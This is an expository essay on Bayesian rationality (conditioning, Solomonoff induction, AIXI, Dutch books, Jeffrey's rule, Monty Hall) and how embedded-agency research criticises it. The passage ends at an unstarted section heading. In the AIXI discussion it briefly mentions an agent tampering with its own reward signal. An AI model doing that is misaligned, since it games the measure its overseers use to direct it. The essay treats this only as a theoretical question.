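# Embedded agency and ontology identification as criticisms of the Bayesian agent

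## The Bayesian agent and its five assumptions

Bayesian theories of rationality represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities, and its learning as the revision of those probabilities in response to evidence. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed these theories for people. Artificial intelligence researchers later used them to build a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In that model, the agent is outside the world it studies. It has a complete list of the ways the world could be, receives observations through a fixed channel, and removes from the list any possibilities that the observations contradict.

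Actual reasoners, human or artificial, are physical parts of the world they reason about. Researchers who study *embedded agency* try to work out what a theory of rationality looks like when it accounts for this. The related problem of *ontology identification* is how an agent that has learned its own model of the world can find in that model the things its goals refer to. Work on both problems has led to criticisms of the Bayesian agent, and understanding them requires an exact definition of that agent.

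### Prior, likelihood and conditioning

The agent starts with a *hypothesis space*, the set of possible worlds or models to which it gives positive probability. Its *prior* $P(h)$ is the probability it gives to a hypothesis $h$ before some piece of evidence $e$ comes in. The *likelihood* $P(e \mid h)$ is how probable $e$ would be if $h$ were true. On learning $e$, and nothing besides, the agent replaces $P(h)$ with

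$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

This replacement is called *conditioning*. The denominator is the probability the agent gave to $e$ beforehand, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The formula rests on the usual definition of conditional probability, $P(E \mid F) = P(E \text{ and } F)/P(F)$. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, justifies this definition for long-run frequencies with a die. Alice wins if a fair die shows three or less. If the die is rolled $6n$ times and the even results are deleted, about $3n$ rolls remain. Alice wins about $2n$ of them (the ones and the threes), so her probability of winning given an odd number is 2/3. Conditioning adds a rule about belief to this arithmetic: if Alice hears that the number was odd, her probability of winning should become 2/3.

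### Solomonoff induction

The rule does not specify how to choose the prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting a sequence of bits. The hypotheses are computer programs, and a program of length $\ell$ gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs get more weight.

A toy version with three programs illustrates the mechanism. Program A is 2 bits long and prints 1111…; B is 3 bits long and prints 1010…; C is 3 bits long and prints 0000…. The raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They sum to 1/2, so the agent doubles them to get a prior.

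| Program | Output | Prior | After seeing "1" | After seeing "10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 bits) | 1111… | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B (3 bits) | 1010… | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C (3 bits) | 0000… | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Since each program prints a definite sequence, every likelihood is either 1 or 0, and conditioning amounts to deletion. The first "1" removes C. A was twice as probable as B before and remains so afterwards; the two simply share out what C has lost. After that first bit the agent expects another 1 with probability 2/3. When a 0 arrives instead, only B is left, and from then on the agent predicts every bit with certainty. (Had the sequence begun 100, nothing would be left, and the formula would ask the agent to divide zero by zero.)

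*Solomonoff induction* is the same procedure with all computable hypotheses in place of three. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as deletion too: at each step the agent removes every machine whose output tape disagrees with the bit just observed, then predicts the next bit from the weight of the machines that remain. Formally, fix a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program. The prior probability of a string $x$ is

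$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs whose output starts with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the truth whenever a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the data. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the bound as

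$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{x_{<t}} \mu(x_{<t})\,\bigl(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + O(1).$$

The left side is the expected squared gap between the agent's probability for the next bit and the true one, summed over all time. On the right, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most about 347, plus a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The sum can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities.

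For a deterministic sequence, the proof of this bound is short. Let $a_t$ be the probability the agent gives to the bit that actually comes at step $t$. Every such probability satisfies $(1-a_t)^2 \le -\tfrac12 \ln a_t$. Summing over all steps turns the right side into $-\tfrac12$ times the logarithm of the product of the $a_t$, and that product is the probability the agent initially gave to the entire true sequence. This probability is at least the prior of the true program, so the sum of the squared shortfalls $(1-a_t)^2$ is at most $-\tfrac12$ times the logarithm of that prior. In the toy case, if B is true, the agent gives the first bit probability 3/4, the second 1/3, and every later bit probability 1. The squared shortfalls are 1/16 and 4/9, which total about 0.51, below the bound of $-\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac14 \approx 0.69$. The bound depends entirely on the prior probability of the true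 program, and it goes to infinity as that prior goes to zero.

Solomonoff's prior has known problems even as pure theory. Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so the weights of $x0$ and $x1$ can add up to less than the weight of $x$, and one has to normalise or count "the sequence stops here" as another outcome. The prior also depends on the choice of $U$, because a string that is simple in one programming language may be complicated in another. No algorithm can compute the prior. Defenders answer that priors built on different machines converge with enough data, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers cannot be combined, because the computable approximations do not always converge with one another. This objection concerns only the prior and leaves in place the assumption that the agent is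 outside the world.

### AIXI

A predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* extends Solomonoff's idea to an agent that acts. At each step $k$ it sends out an action $a_k$ and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from MIRI, write its choice as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

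It is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. Each $q$ is a program for an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts, and the sum collects the weight of every program that would answer actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with percepts $o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m$. The percepts up to step $k-1$ have already happened, so any program that gets them wrong contributes nothing. Conditioning is thus built into the formula. (Hutter leaves out the normalising denominator, since dividing every option by the same number does not change which is best.)

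The bracket adds up the rewards from now until a final step $m$, the *horizon*. Sums and maxima alternate in front of the bracket. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent will have perceived by then, so the plan for step $k+5$ can depend on what happens at step $k+4$. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. The agent performs it, reads the next percept and calculates again.

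The horizon is somewhat arbitrary. Soares imagines a button that makes the agent lose 1 point when pressed, gain 10 points $h$ steps later, and lose 100 points one step after that. An AIXI that looks exactly $h$ steps ahead counts the 10-point gain but not the 100-point loss, so it keeps pressing the button even after it has learned how the button works.

Hutter calls AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he proves a weaker result than Solomonoff's. AIXI's predictions of its percepts converge for the actions it actually takes. But he notes that no active agent can satisfy a bound on its rewards like the one for pure prediction, because a wrong action, unlike a wrong forecast, can change everything that comes afterwards. Hutter instead proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least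 one. He expects AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense but does not prove it.

### Why condition at all

So far we have assumed conditioning without defending it. Its best-known defence appeals to betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would find individually acceptable given its own probabilities, but that together lose it money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose $0.20 either way. Neth traces such arguments for the probability axioms to Bruno de Finetti's 1937 work.

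The same device works against an agent that plans to revise its beliefs by some other rule. For example, Alice might plan to change her probability of a low number to 1/2 instead of 2/3 if she hears that her die landed odd. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two tickets. The first costs $8 and pays $12 if the number is low, with a full refund if the number is even. The second costs $1 and pays $2 if the number is odd. Both prices are fair by her present probabilities. If the number is even, she gets her $8 back and loses $1 on the second ticket. If it is odd, the second ticket pays $2 and the bookmaker buys back the first for $6, its value by her new probability. She has paid $9 and received $8, so she again loses $1. If she had planned to move above 2/3, say to 5/6, he would reverse only the first bet. He would buy that ticket from her for $8, with the same refund if the number is even,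 and sell it back to her for $10 if the number is odd. She would still buy the second ticket from him and would lose $1 in either case. Conditioning is the only plan that leaves the bookmaker no set of bets on which she is certain to lose.

Savage, the statistician who axiomatized subjective probability and expected utility, derived conditioning differently. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*. Applied to gambles, it implies that Alice's preferences on learning $F$ should match her current preferences between gambles that differ only if $F$ occurs, and the ratio formula follows from that.

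Binmore points out that a Dutch book argument assumes Alice will take one side or the other of any bet, which he calls a very strong assumption. He also stresses that following the rules makes her beliefs consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can hold coherent probabilities that have little to do with the wheel. The bookmaker's scheme also requires Alice to have settled her plan in advance, and both of them to know beforehand that the news will be "odd" or "even" and that she will take it in correctly. The model already assumes this last condition.

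### The five assumptions

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the betting arguments share a good deal of scaffolding. Five assumptions carry most of the weight.

1. *Separation.* The agent and the environment are distinct processes that affect each other only through fixed input and output channels. Hutter models them as two Turing machines that share two tapes. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Soares describes the result as an impregnable separation with two slits in it, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. Because the environment is a function of the agent's actions, the question "what would happen if I did something else?" always has an answer: run the same program on a different input.

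2. *Delivered evidence.* Each observation arrives as a proposition, drawn from alternatives the agent could have listed beforehand, and the agent becomes certain of it. Noise is allowed inside the environment, so a camera may be unreliable. But there is never any doubt about which symbol the camera sent or whether the agent read it properly.

3. *Realizability.* The true environment is in the hypothesis space. Solomonoff's bound contains this assumption in the term $K(\mu)$, which is finite only if $\mu$ is computable. Hutter assumes nothing else about the environment, and he considers this much safe because the part of the world that matters to humans seems to be mainly computable. It comes at a price, though. An agent that weighs every computable environment is itself uncomputable, so no environment on its list could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant remark that such an agent consists of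 a more powerful sort of stuff than the world it acts on.

4. *Logical omniscience.* The agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. In the toy case it knows what each program prints without having to wait for the answer. Hutter draws out how much this grants with the example of RSA encryption, which is secure because factoring a large number takes an impractically long time. AIXI, given the public key and the encrypted message, has an easy task, since a short program describes the decryption, and AIXI's definition counts the data it needs and ignores the computing time. Savage saw the same thing in ordinary logic: a person who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand.

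5. *Fixed ontology.* An ontology is the set of basic objects and properties in terms of which a model describes the world. The agent's goals are stated either over its percepts or over a vocabulary that never changes. AIXI is of the first kind, since it maximises a number that arrives through the input channel. Savage's decision maker is of the second: an act is a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world, and the list of consequences stays the same throughout. Neither can find that a better theory of the world has left its goal without an object. A goal about things outside the agent, such as making as much diamond as possible, has no such protection.

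The assumptions depend on one another. The Dutch book against Alice requires delivered evidence. The convergence theorem requires realizability, and it also requires logical omniscience, because the agent must know what the programs print to delete those that disagree with the data. The assumptions are still distinct, so an argument that weakens one may not affect the others.

### Limits that the theory's proponents saw

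Savage would not have been surprised that his theory fails for an agent that is small compared with its world. His standard example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With three acts and two states of the egg, the whole problem fits in a table. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage uses four states instead of two. He puts any ignorance about consequences into a finer list of states and any later choice into a more detailed act, so in principle a person makes a single decision that covers an entire life.

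Savage called that prospect "utterly ridiculous". He named the principle behind it after the proverb "Look before you leap", and thought people could not follow it even to plan a picnic or play chess. His theory was for *small worlds*, problems simplified enough that one can consider every possibility in advance. He admitted that he had no criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience, for which no sharp general principles exist.

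Binmore reads this restriction as changing the role of conditioning. Before Savage's axioms apply, Alice has to imagine each possible course of future evidence, ask what she would believe after it, and adjust these imagined beliefs until they are consistent. Only then can a single prior summarise them, and applying Bayes' rule becomes book-keeping that saves her from memorising the results. If something happens that she never considered, the rule offers no guidance, and she may reasonably want to think again with a new list of states. Binmore accuses later Bayesians of forgetting the restriction and treating the rule as the whole of rational learning. The charge applies directly to Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which take the largest hypothesis space they can define and assume that the work of imagining and adjusting beliefs is already done.

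Hutter discusses giving his agent a body. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, with too little time to learn that it should have recharged. He concludes that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in capacity to survive. He also considers an agent that tampers with its own reward signal, and thinks AIXI would probably not do this because tampering is unlikely to help it survive for long. Both cases fit poorly with his set-up, in which the agent and environment are two machines joined by tapes and nothing the environment does can stop the agent from computing. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the tapes connect the two.

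The theory's advocates have also described evidence in terms that fit poorly with separation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long promoted Bayesian reasoning, explains in *What is Evidence?* (2007) how a person comes to believe that their shoelaces are untied. Sunlight bounces off the laces, photons strike the retina, nerve impulses travel to the visual areas of the brain, and a belief forms. On this account, evidence is an event linked by cause and effect to the thing one wants to know about, and it must turn out differently depending on how that thing is. A machine that beeps for winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps for losing ones. Photons from the laces can leave photographic film in a usefully different state, but not a rock.

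Yudkowsky requires the event and its object to have positive mutual information, meaning that learning one must, on average, reduce uncertainty about the other. This account is consistent with the formula for conditioning, but it adds the physical process by which the agent learns the proposition $e$, and that process can fail. Yudkowsky also asks his readers to explain why their own habits of thought should produce beliefs that match reality. AIXI cannot represent that question about its own thinking, because none of its hypotheses include the tape on which it computes.

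### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant combine these ideas in a contrast between two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any input. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic"; another common name is *Cartesian*, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

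Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, so she has no separate function that takes her actions as input. The action she will take is itself a fact about that environment. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that another would have been worse. She is smaller than her world and cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of it, let alone a list of models that includes the true one. She can change how she thinks, but has to worry about whether the changes will preserve her goals. Because she is made of the same material as everything else, parts of her mind may start to work against her.

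Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of the world around it. They warn that these features are connected. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is. Soares uses the term *naturalized induction* for the learning side of Emmy's predicament, in which the learner has to infer the universe that computes it.

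Emmy violates separation because she is part of the world she reasons about, and her limited size makes realizability and logical omniscience doubtful too. But some weaknesses of the Bayesian agent don't come from being embedded. Savage's mathematics student would be no closer to knowing the ten-thousandth digit of π from outside the universe. Alexei avoids problems with his ontology only as long as he plays for the score on the screen. If he came to care about the creatures in the game, he would have to work out which parts of each program that might be running were the creatures, and his ability to predict what the programs print would not tell him.

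## Evidence that does not arrive as a certain proposition

Conditioning makes an agent certain of whatever it conditions on, and nothing the agent learns later can lower that probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this assumes the agent will certainly update on an evidence proposition $E$ if it is true, and will certainly not update on it if it is false. A computer reading bits from a camera comes close to meeting this assumption, but a person looking at something in bad light does not. Someone who hears only the facts that another person chose to pass on can also go wrong, even if all of them are true.

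### A cloth by candlelight

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Before looking, the observer gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to its being green, blue and violet. Afterwards the probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the observer is still not certain of any colour. Jeffrey doubted that the change had to come from becoming certain of some proposition, however carefully phrased. Being certain that "the cloth looks greenish", for example, is not enough to justify these particular probabilities, because that sentence would be true of both a clear greenish look and a murky one, which would justify different numbers.

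The new probabilities for colour affect other beliefs. Suppose the cloth will sell tomorrow with probability 0.4 if it is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet. Before the observation, the probability of a sale is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. Afterwards it is $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.42$.

*Jeffrey's rule* generalises this calculation. Take a partition $E_1, \ldots, E_n$, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and suppose that experience changes their probabilities to $q_1, \ldots, q_n$. The new probability of any proposition $H$ is then

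$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_{i} P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E_i)\, q_i .$$

When one of the $q_i$ is 1, this is ordinary conditioning. The rule requires *rigidity*, which means that experience may change the probabilities of the $E_i$ but not any probability conditional on an $E_i$. In the example, looking at the cloth changes the observer's opinion about its colour but not about how well each colour sells. If the candle also reveals a moth hole, rigidity fails, because a violet cloth with a hole no longer has a 0.8 chance of selling. The observer then needs a finer partition that covers holes as well as colours.

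Given rigidity, the rule follows from the probability axioms. The betting argument for conditioning also applies, since a bookmaker can exploit an agent who plans to make this kind of uncertain update in any other way. But avoiding such exploitation does not guarantee accuracy. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that for some sequences of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, one can foresee that an agent who follows the rule will go wrong, even though rigidity holds.

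### Where the new numbers come from

Critics of Jeffrey's rule complained early on that its results depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben usually go to parties together. The probability is 0.4 that both are at tonight's party, 0.4 that neither is, 0.1 that only Anna is, and 0.1 that only Ben is. A glimpse of someone who might be Ben raises the probability that he is there from 0.5 to 0.6. A second glimpse, of someone who might be Anna, then raises the probability that she is there to 0.6.

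| Update | Anna is there | Ben is there |
|---|---|---|
| Ben to 0.6, then Anna to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Anna to 0.6, then Ben to 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Odds on each multiplied by 3/2, in either order | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The same two glimpses lead to different beliefs depending on their order. Jeffrey's defenders reply that a glimpse shouldn't be expected to produce the same number, 0.6, regardless of what came before it. The philosopher Richard Bradley gives an example in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005). He finds an unsigned essay in his pigeonhole and is 90% sure that it is from a certain student. Then he gets a message from the student doubting that the essay will be ready, and his confidence drops to 30%. Had he read the message first, his confidence might have gone to 10% and then risen to 30% when he found the essay. The experiences and the final opinion are the same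 in either order, but the intermediate numbers should differ.

This answers the complaint about order but makes it more important to explain how an experience determines the numbers. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience supplies a factor by which to multiply the odds. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, as the last row of the table shows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended a similar method, called *virtual evidence*, in which the agent updates as if it had learned some proposition with the given likelihood ratio, without having to say what the proposition is. Demski remarks, in a note to the talk that Demski and Pace published, that simply jumping to 90% is intuitively alarming to a Bayesian, whereas virtual evidence seems natural.

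The method also suits other people's opinions. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a reader who gives an event a probability of 40% and then finds that a newspaper columnist gives it 80%. They show that if the order in which one reads columnists is to make no difference, there is strong reason to merge the probabilities by multiplying their odds. Multiplying 2:3 by 4:1 gives a probability of about 73%, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 60%.

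Daniel Garber found a flaw in Field's proposal. Repeated glances at the same figure in the same dim light add almost no information after the first, but if each glance multiplies the odds by 3/2, ten glances raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.98. Multiplying the odds this way is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and you have to know something about where they came from to tell whether they are.

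Jonathan Weisberg's 2009 objection is harder to answer. It concerns evidence that later turns out to be unreliable. Miller, a philosopher who replies to Weisberg, gives an example. He wonders what colour his daughter's new bike is, and whether a colleague was joking about having slipped him a drug that causes colour hallucinations. Suppose the bike is blue with probability 0.3, he took the drug with probability 0.1, the two are independent, and the drug makes everything look blue. At home the bike looks blue, and he raises the probability that it is blue to 0.81. If he applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition "blue" and "not blue", rigidity keeps the probability of the drug at 0.1 conditional on each. Colour and drug therefore remain independent, so the probability that the bike is blue stays at 0.81 when the colleague confesses to drugging him. It should fall back to 0.3, because the drug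 would have made a bike of any colour look blue.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity plainly fails. With four possibilities instead of two, the look gives 0.73 to "blue, no drug", 0.08 to "blue, drug", 0.19 to "not blue, drug" and zero to "not blue, no drug". Blue again gets 0.81 in total, but on learning of the drug Miller would now return to 0.3 for blue. Miller replies that conditioning is only one part of the Bayesian account of perception, and that the part which turns experience into inputs need not preserve independence. Gallow thinks Weisberg is right, since neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule covers evidence whose meaning depends on one's theories, and proposes a new rule that does. In *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, Schwarz suggests that the same experience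 may bear on different partitions at different times. For example, someone who knows that a tablecloth is green, but doesn't know the lighting, learns about the lighting by looking at the cloth.

Wagner's repair works, but it removes much of the reason to use Jeffrey's rule. The four numbers above come from assumptions about how likely the bike was to look blue in each of the four cases. An agent that can make those assumptions can condition on "it looked blue to me" and get the same result. Jeffrey's rule is most needed when the agent has no such model of the experience, but then the agent has no principled way to choose the partition or the numbers.

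Rigidity may not even be desirable. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that when we learn that $E$ is true, we sometimes also change our views about what makes it true. Someone who learns that somebody is home by hearing a piano should become more confident that it is the one family member who plays. "Somebody is home" now has probability one, but the probabilities conditional on it have changed too. Yablo offers a rule that takes both changes as input. A conventional Bayesian would answer that the evidence was that a piano was playing in the house, which is a stronger proposition than "somebody is home".

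### Monty Hall and the protocol

In the Monty Hall puzzle, the evidence is clear and conditioning still gives the wrong answer. On a game show, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, shows her a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. If she conditions on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get probability 1/2, and she has no reason to switch.

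But she has also learned that the host opened door 3. Suppose he always opens a door that has a goat behind it and that she did not pick, and tosses a coin if he has a choice. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is $\tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac13$. Conditional on what he did, her own door has the car with probability

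$$\frac{1/6}{1/6 + 1/3} = \frac13,$$

so she should switch.

The coin toss matters. If the host opens door 3 with probability $r$ when the car is behind door 1, the answer becomes $r/(1+r)$. This equals 1/2 only for a host who opens door 3 whenever he can. Such a host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so on seeing him do that the contestant should give her own door probability zero, and conditioning on "not behind door 2" would again have told her 1/2. No habit of the host's makes 1/2 right in both cases. (She can still decide without knowing $r$, because $r/(1+r)$ is never more than 1/2 and switching therefore never lowers her chances.)

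Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, follow Glenn Shafer's 1985 diagnosis that the contestant conditions in the wrong space. Before she can use a report as evidence, she needs a *protocol*, a specification of what the host would have said or done in each circumstance. Grünwald and Halpern call the set of possible car positions the "naive space". Their "sophisticated space" is a set of pairs, each containing a state of the world and a report the agent might receive in that state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer. They stress that the mistake is not peculiar to subjective probabilities, since someone who had watched the show for years and counted frequencies could make it too.

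### When the naive calculation is right

It would be convenient to ignore the protocol whenever it makes no difference. Statisticians who work with missing data know exactly when that is: the reports must satisfy a condition called *coarsening at random*. Let a report be a set $U$ of states, meaning "the true state is one of these". The condition is that

$$P(\text{report } U \mid w) = P(\text{report } U \mid w')$$

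for any two states $w$ and $w'$ in $U$ that have positive probability. Within $U$, in other words, the true state has no influence on whether the agent hears "$U$". The probability of $w$ after the report is proportional to $P(w)\,P(\text{report } U \mid w)$, and if the second factor is the same throughout $U$ it cancels, leaving $P(w)/P(U)$, which is the naive answer.

The host cannot satisfy this condition. His two possible reports amount to {1, 2} and {1, 3}. He has to report {1, 2} when the car is behind door 2, so the condition requires him to report {1, 2} whenever the car is behind door 1. By the same reasoning about door 3, he would also have to report {1, 3} whenever the car is behind door 1. Grünwald and Halpern show that the same contradiction arises whenever there are only two possible reports, both sometimes occur, and their overlap has a probability strictly between zero and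 one. The condition holds under every protocol only if the possible reports are mutually exclusive. Grünwald's *Safe Probability* (2016) draws the practical lesson that the overlap is reason enough for the contestant to distrust the naive calculation, even if she hasn't analysed the host's habits.

An agent can safely condition on some reports that overlap. Suppose it has several sensors, each of which sorts the states of the world into mutually exclusive readings, and which sensor is on does not depend on the state of the world. Grünwald and Halpern show that coarsening at random then holds, so the agent can condition on whatever reading it gets. It can also ignore a blank reading from a thermometer that fails at random, but a blank is evidence of cold if the thermometer tends to fail in frost.

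Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that an agent cannot test from the reports alone whether its thermometer satisfies coarsening at random, because for any pattern of reports, some mechanism that satisfies the condition would have produced it. Grünwald and Halpern qualify this result. The mechanism that fits may have to give probability zero to states that the agent had considered possible. If the agent has good reason, from a source other than the reports, to keep those states, it can reject the condition.

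### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey's general view, which he called *radical probabilism*, went well beyond the rule named after him. Demski argued in a 2020 essay that it suits embedded agents better than the classical theory. He still requires beliefs at any one time to obey the laws of probability, but he drops the assumptions that observation makes a proposition certain, that updates are rigid, and that every rational change of mind comes from an observation. An agent may change almost any probability to almost any other, though it may not raise a probability from zero.

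The betting argument for conditioning can rule this out only if Alice has settled her plan in advance. Demski argues that if she cannot predict her own revisions, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does cannot set up the bets. The remaining constraints apply to the whole course of her beliefs.

The firmest of them is that her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose her probability of rain on Sunday is now 0.7, but she expects it to be 0.6, on average, by Friday. The bookmaker sells her, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. He also pays her 60 cents for a promise to give him, on Friday, one cent for each percentage point of her probability of rain at that time. On Friday she pays him, and he uses the same amount to buy back the ticket. She has lost 10 cents, whatever her Friday probability is.

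Demski adds that the agent's beliefs must settle down. If her probability for some proposition swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her at 30 cents, sell it back at 70, and repeat. She must also be calibrated. If the events to which she gives 80% happen 90% of the time, the bookmaker can buy tickets on them at 85 cents and profit in the long run. Conditioning alone guarantees neither property when the truth is missing from the hypothesis space.

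These two arguments are weaker than the one about Friday, because the bookmaker doesn't know that Alice's opinion will swing back and may be left with a worthless ticket. Demski acknowledges that they are not Dutch books in the traditional sense. He takes his standard from logical induction, a theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements. Under that standard, a betting strategy counts against the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Someone who insists on a guaranteed loss can reject the argument for calibration, and Demski is not sure that calibration holds outside logical induction. For the requirement that beliefs settle down, he cites a different proof, in a paper by Sandy Zabell.

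His case for applying this to embedded agents rests mainly on how thinking changes beliefs. An agent with limited computing power improves its beliefs by calculating, without any new percept. It can't know the result of a calculation before doing it, so it can't predict its updates even if they follow a fixed program. Jeffrey argued from the senses, not from computation. The retina processes its signals before sending them on, the optic nerve is noisy, and the visual cortex processes the signals again, so he saw no point at which a signal stops being external and becomes an observation. He called the search for one "inner-outer hocus pocus".

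A defender of conditioning can reply, like a character in Demski's essay, that any machine has some place where bits enter the main program, and that engineers have good reason to keep that boundary clean. Demski likes Jeffrey's idea of abolishing the boundary but admits that he has not seen Jeffrey do it. Radical probabilism also leaves open where the updates come from. It rules out some histories of belief, but an agent still needs a procedure for generating a good one.

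### What a richer space costs

The best defence of conditioning is to enlarge the space until it contains a proposition for the evidence. For the candlelit cloth, add a proposition $e$ that stands for the exact visual experience, and give it probability 0.7 if the cloth is green, 0.25 if it is blue and 0.0375 if it is violet. Then $P(e) = 0.21 + 0.075 + 0.015 = 0.3$, and conditioning on $e$ gives 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, exactly Jeffrey's numbers. On a finite space, this method can reproduce every update that does not raise a probability from zero. For Monty Hall, conditioning gives the right answer on the sophisticated space.

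Solomonoff induction already works this way. Its hypotheses predict the percepts themselves, and each place on the tape holds only one percept, so the possible reports are mutually exclusive. If a thermometer fails in frost, some program among the hypotheses describes a world where it does. The failures in this section therefore don't count against an agent that has every computable hypothesis and unlimited computing power.

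A smaller agent needs extra resources to make this enlargement. The likelihoods for the cloth were worked out backwards from the answer. To derive the answer, an agent would have needed them before it looked, along with likelihoods for every other experience it might have had. A model that supplies these likelihoods has to include the candle, the eye and whatever lies between the eye and the belief. An embedded agent's model also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links physical states of the world to the agent's own inputs.

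Even without a protocol, there can be too many states to list. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer that tracks which of 100 people have a disease, which gives $2^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{30}$. The computer could instead store the statements it has received, such as "at least seven people are ill", but it may run out of memory, and checking which states fit all of them may be hard. Once a protocol is included, with 1,000 possible statements and ten reports in a row, the sophisticated space could have up to $10^{60}$ members.

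Sometimes the agent cannot write down the space in advance. In a puzzle by Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. One popular method changes her probabilities as little as possible given the message, by minimising relative entropy. It raises the probability of Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, although the message seems to be no evidence for Blue. Adam Grove and Halpern built a sophisticated space in which conditioning leaves Blue at 0.5. But as Grünwald and Halpern point out, Judy would almost certainly not have had such a space in mind before the call, and could not have known what form it needed to take until she heard the message.

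*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops less demanding rules for agents that don't know the reporting mechanism and want to protect themselves against the worst one. These rules still require a list of the possible reports, which the contestant has and Judy does not. An agent that receives an unforeseen kind of message has to add that message to its probability space and choose likelihoods for it after receiving it. The agent can write the result as an application of Bayes' rule, but its earlier probabilities did not determine that result.

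## When the agent is part of the world it learns about

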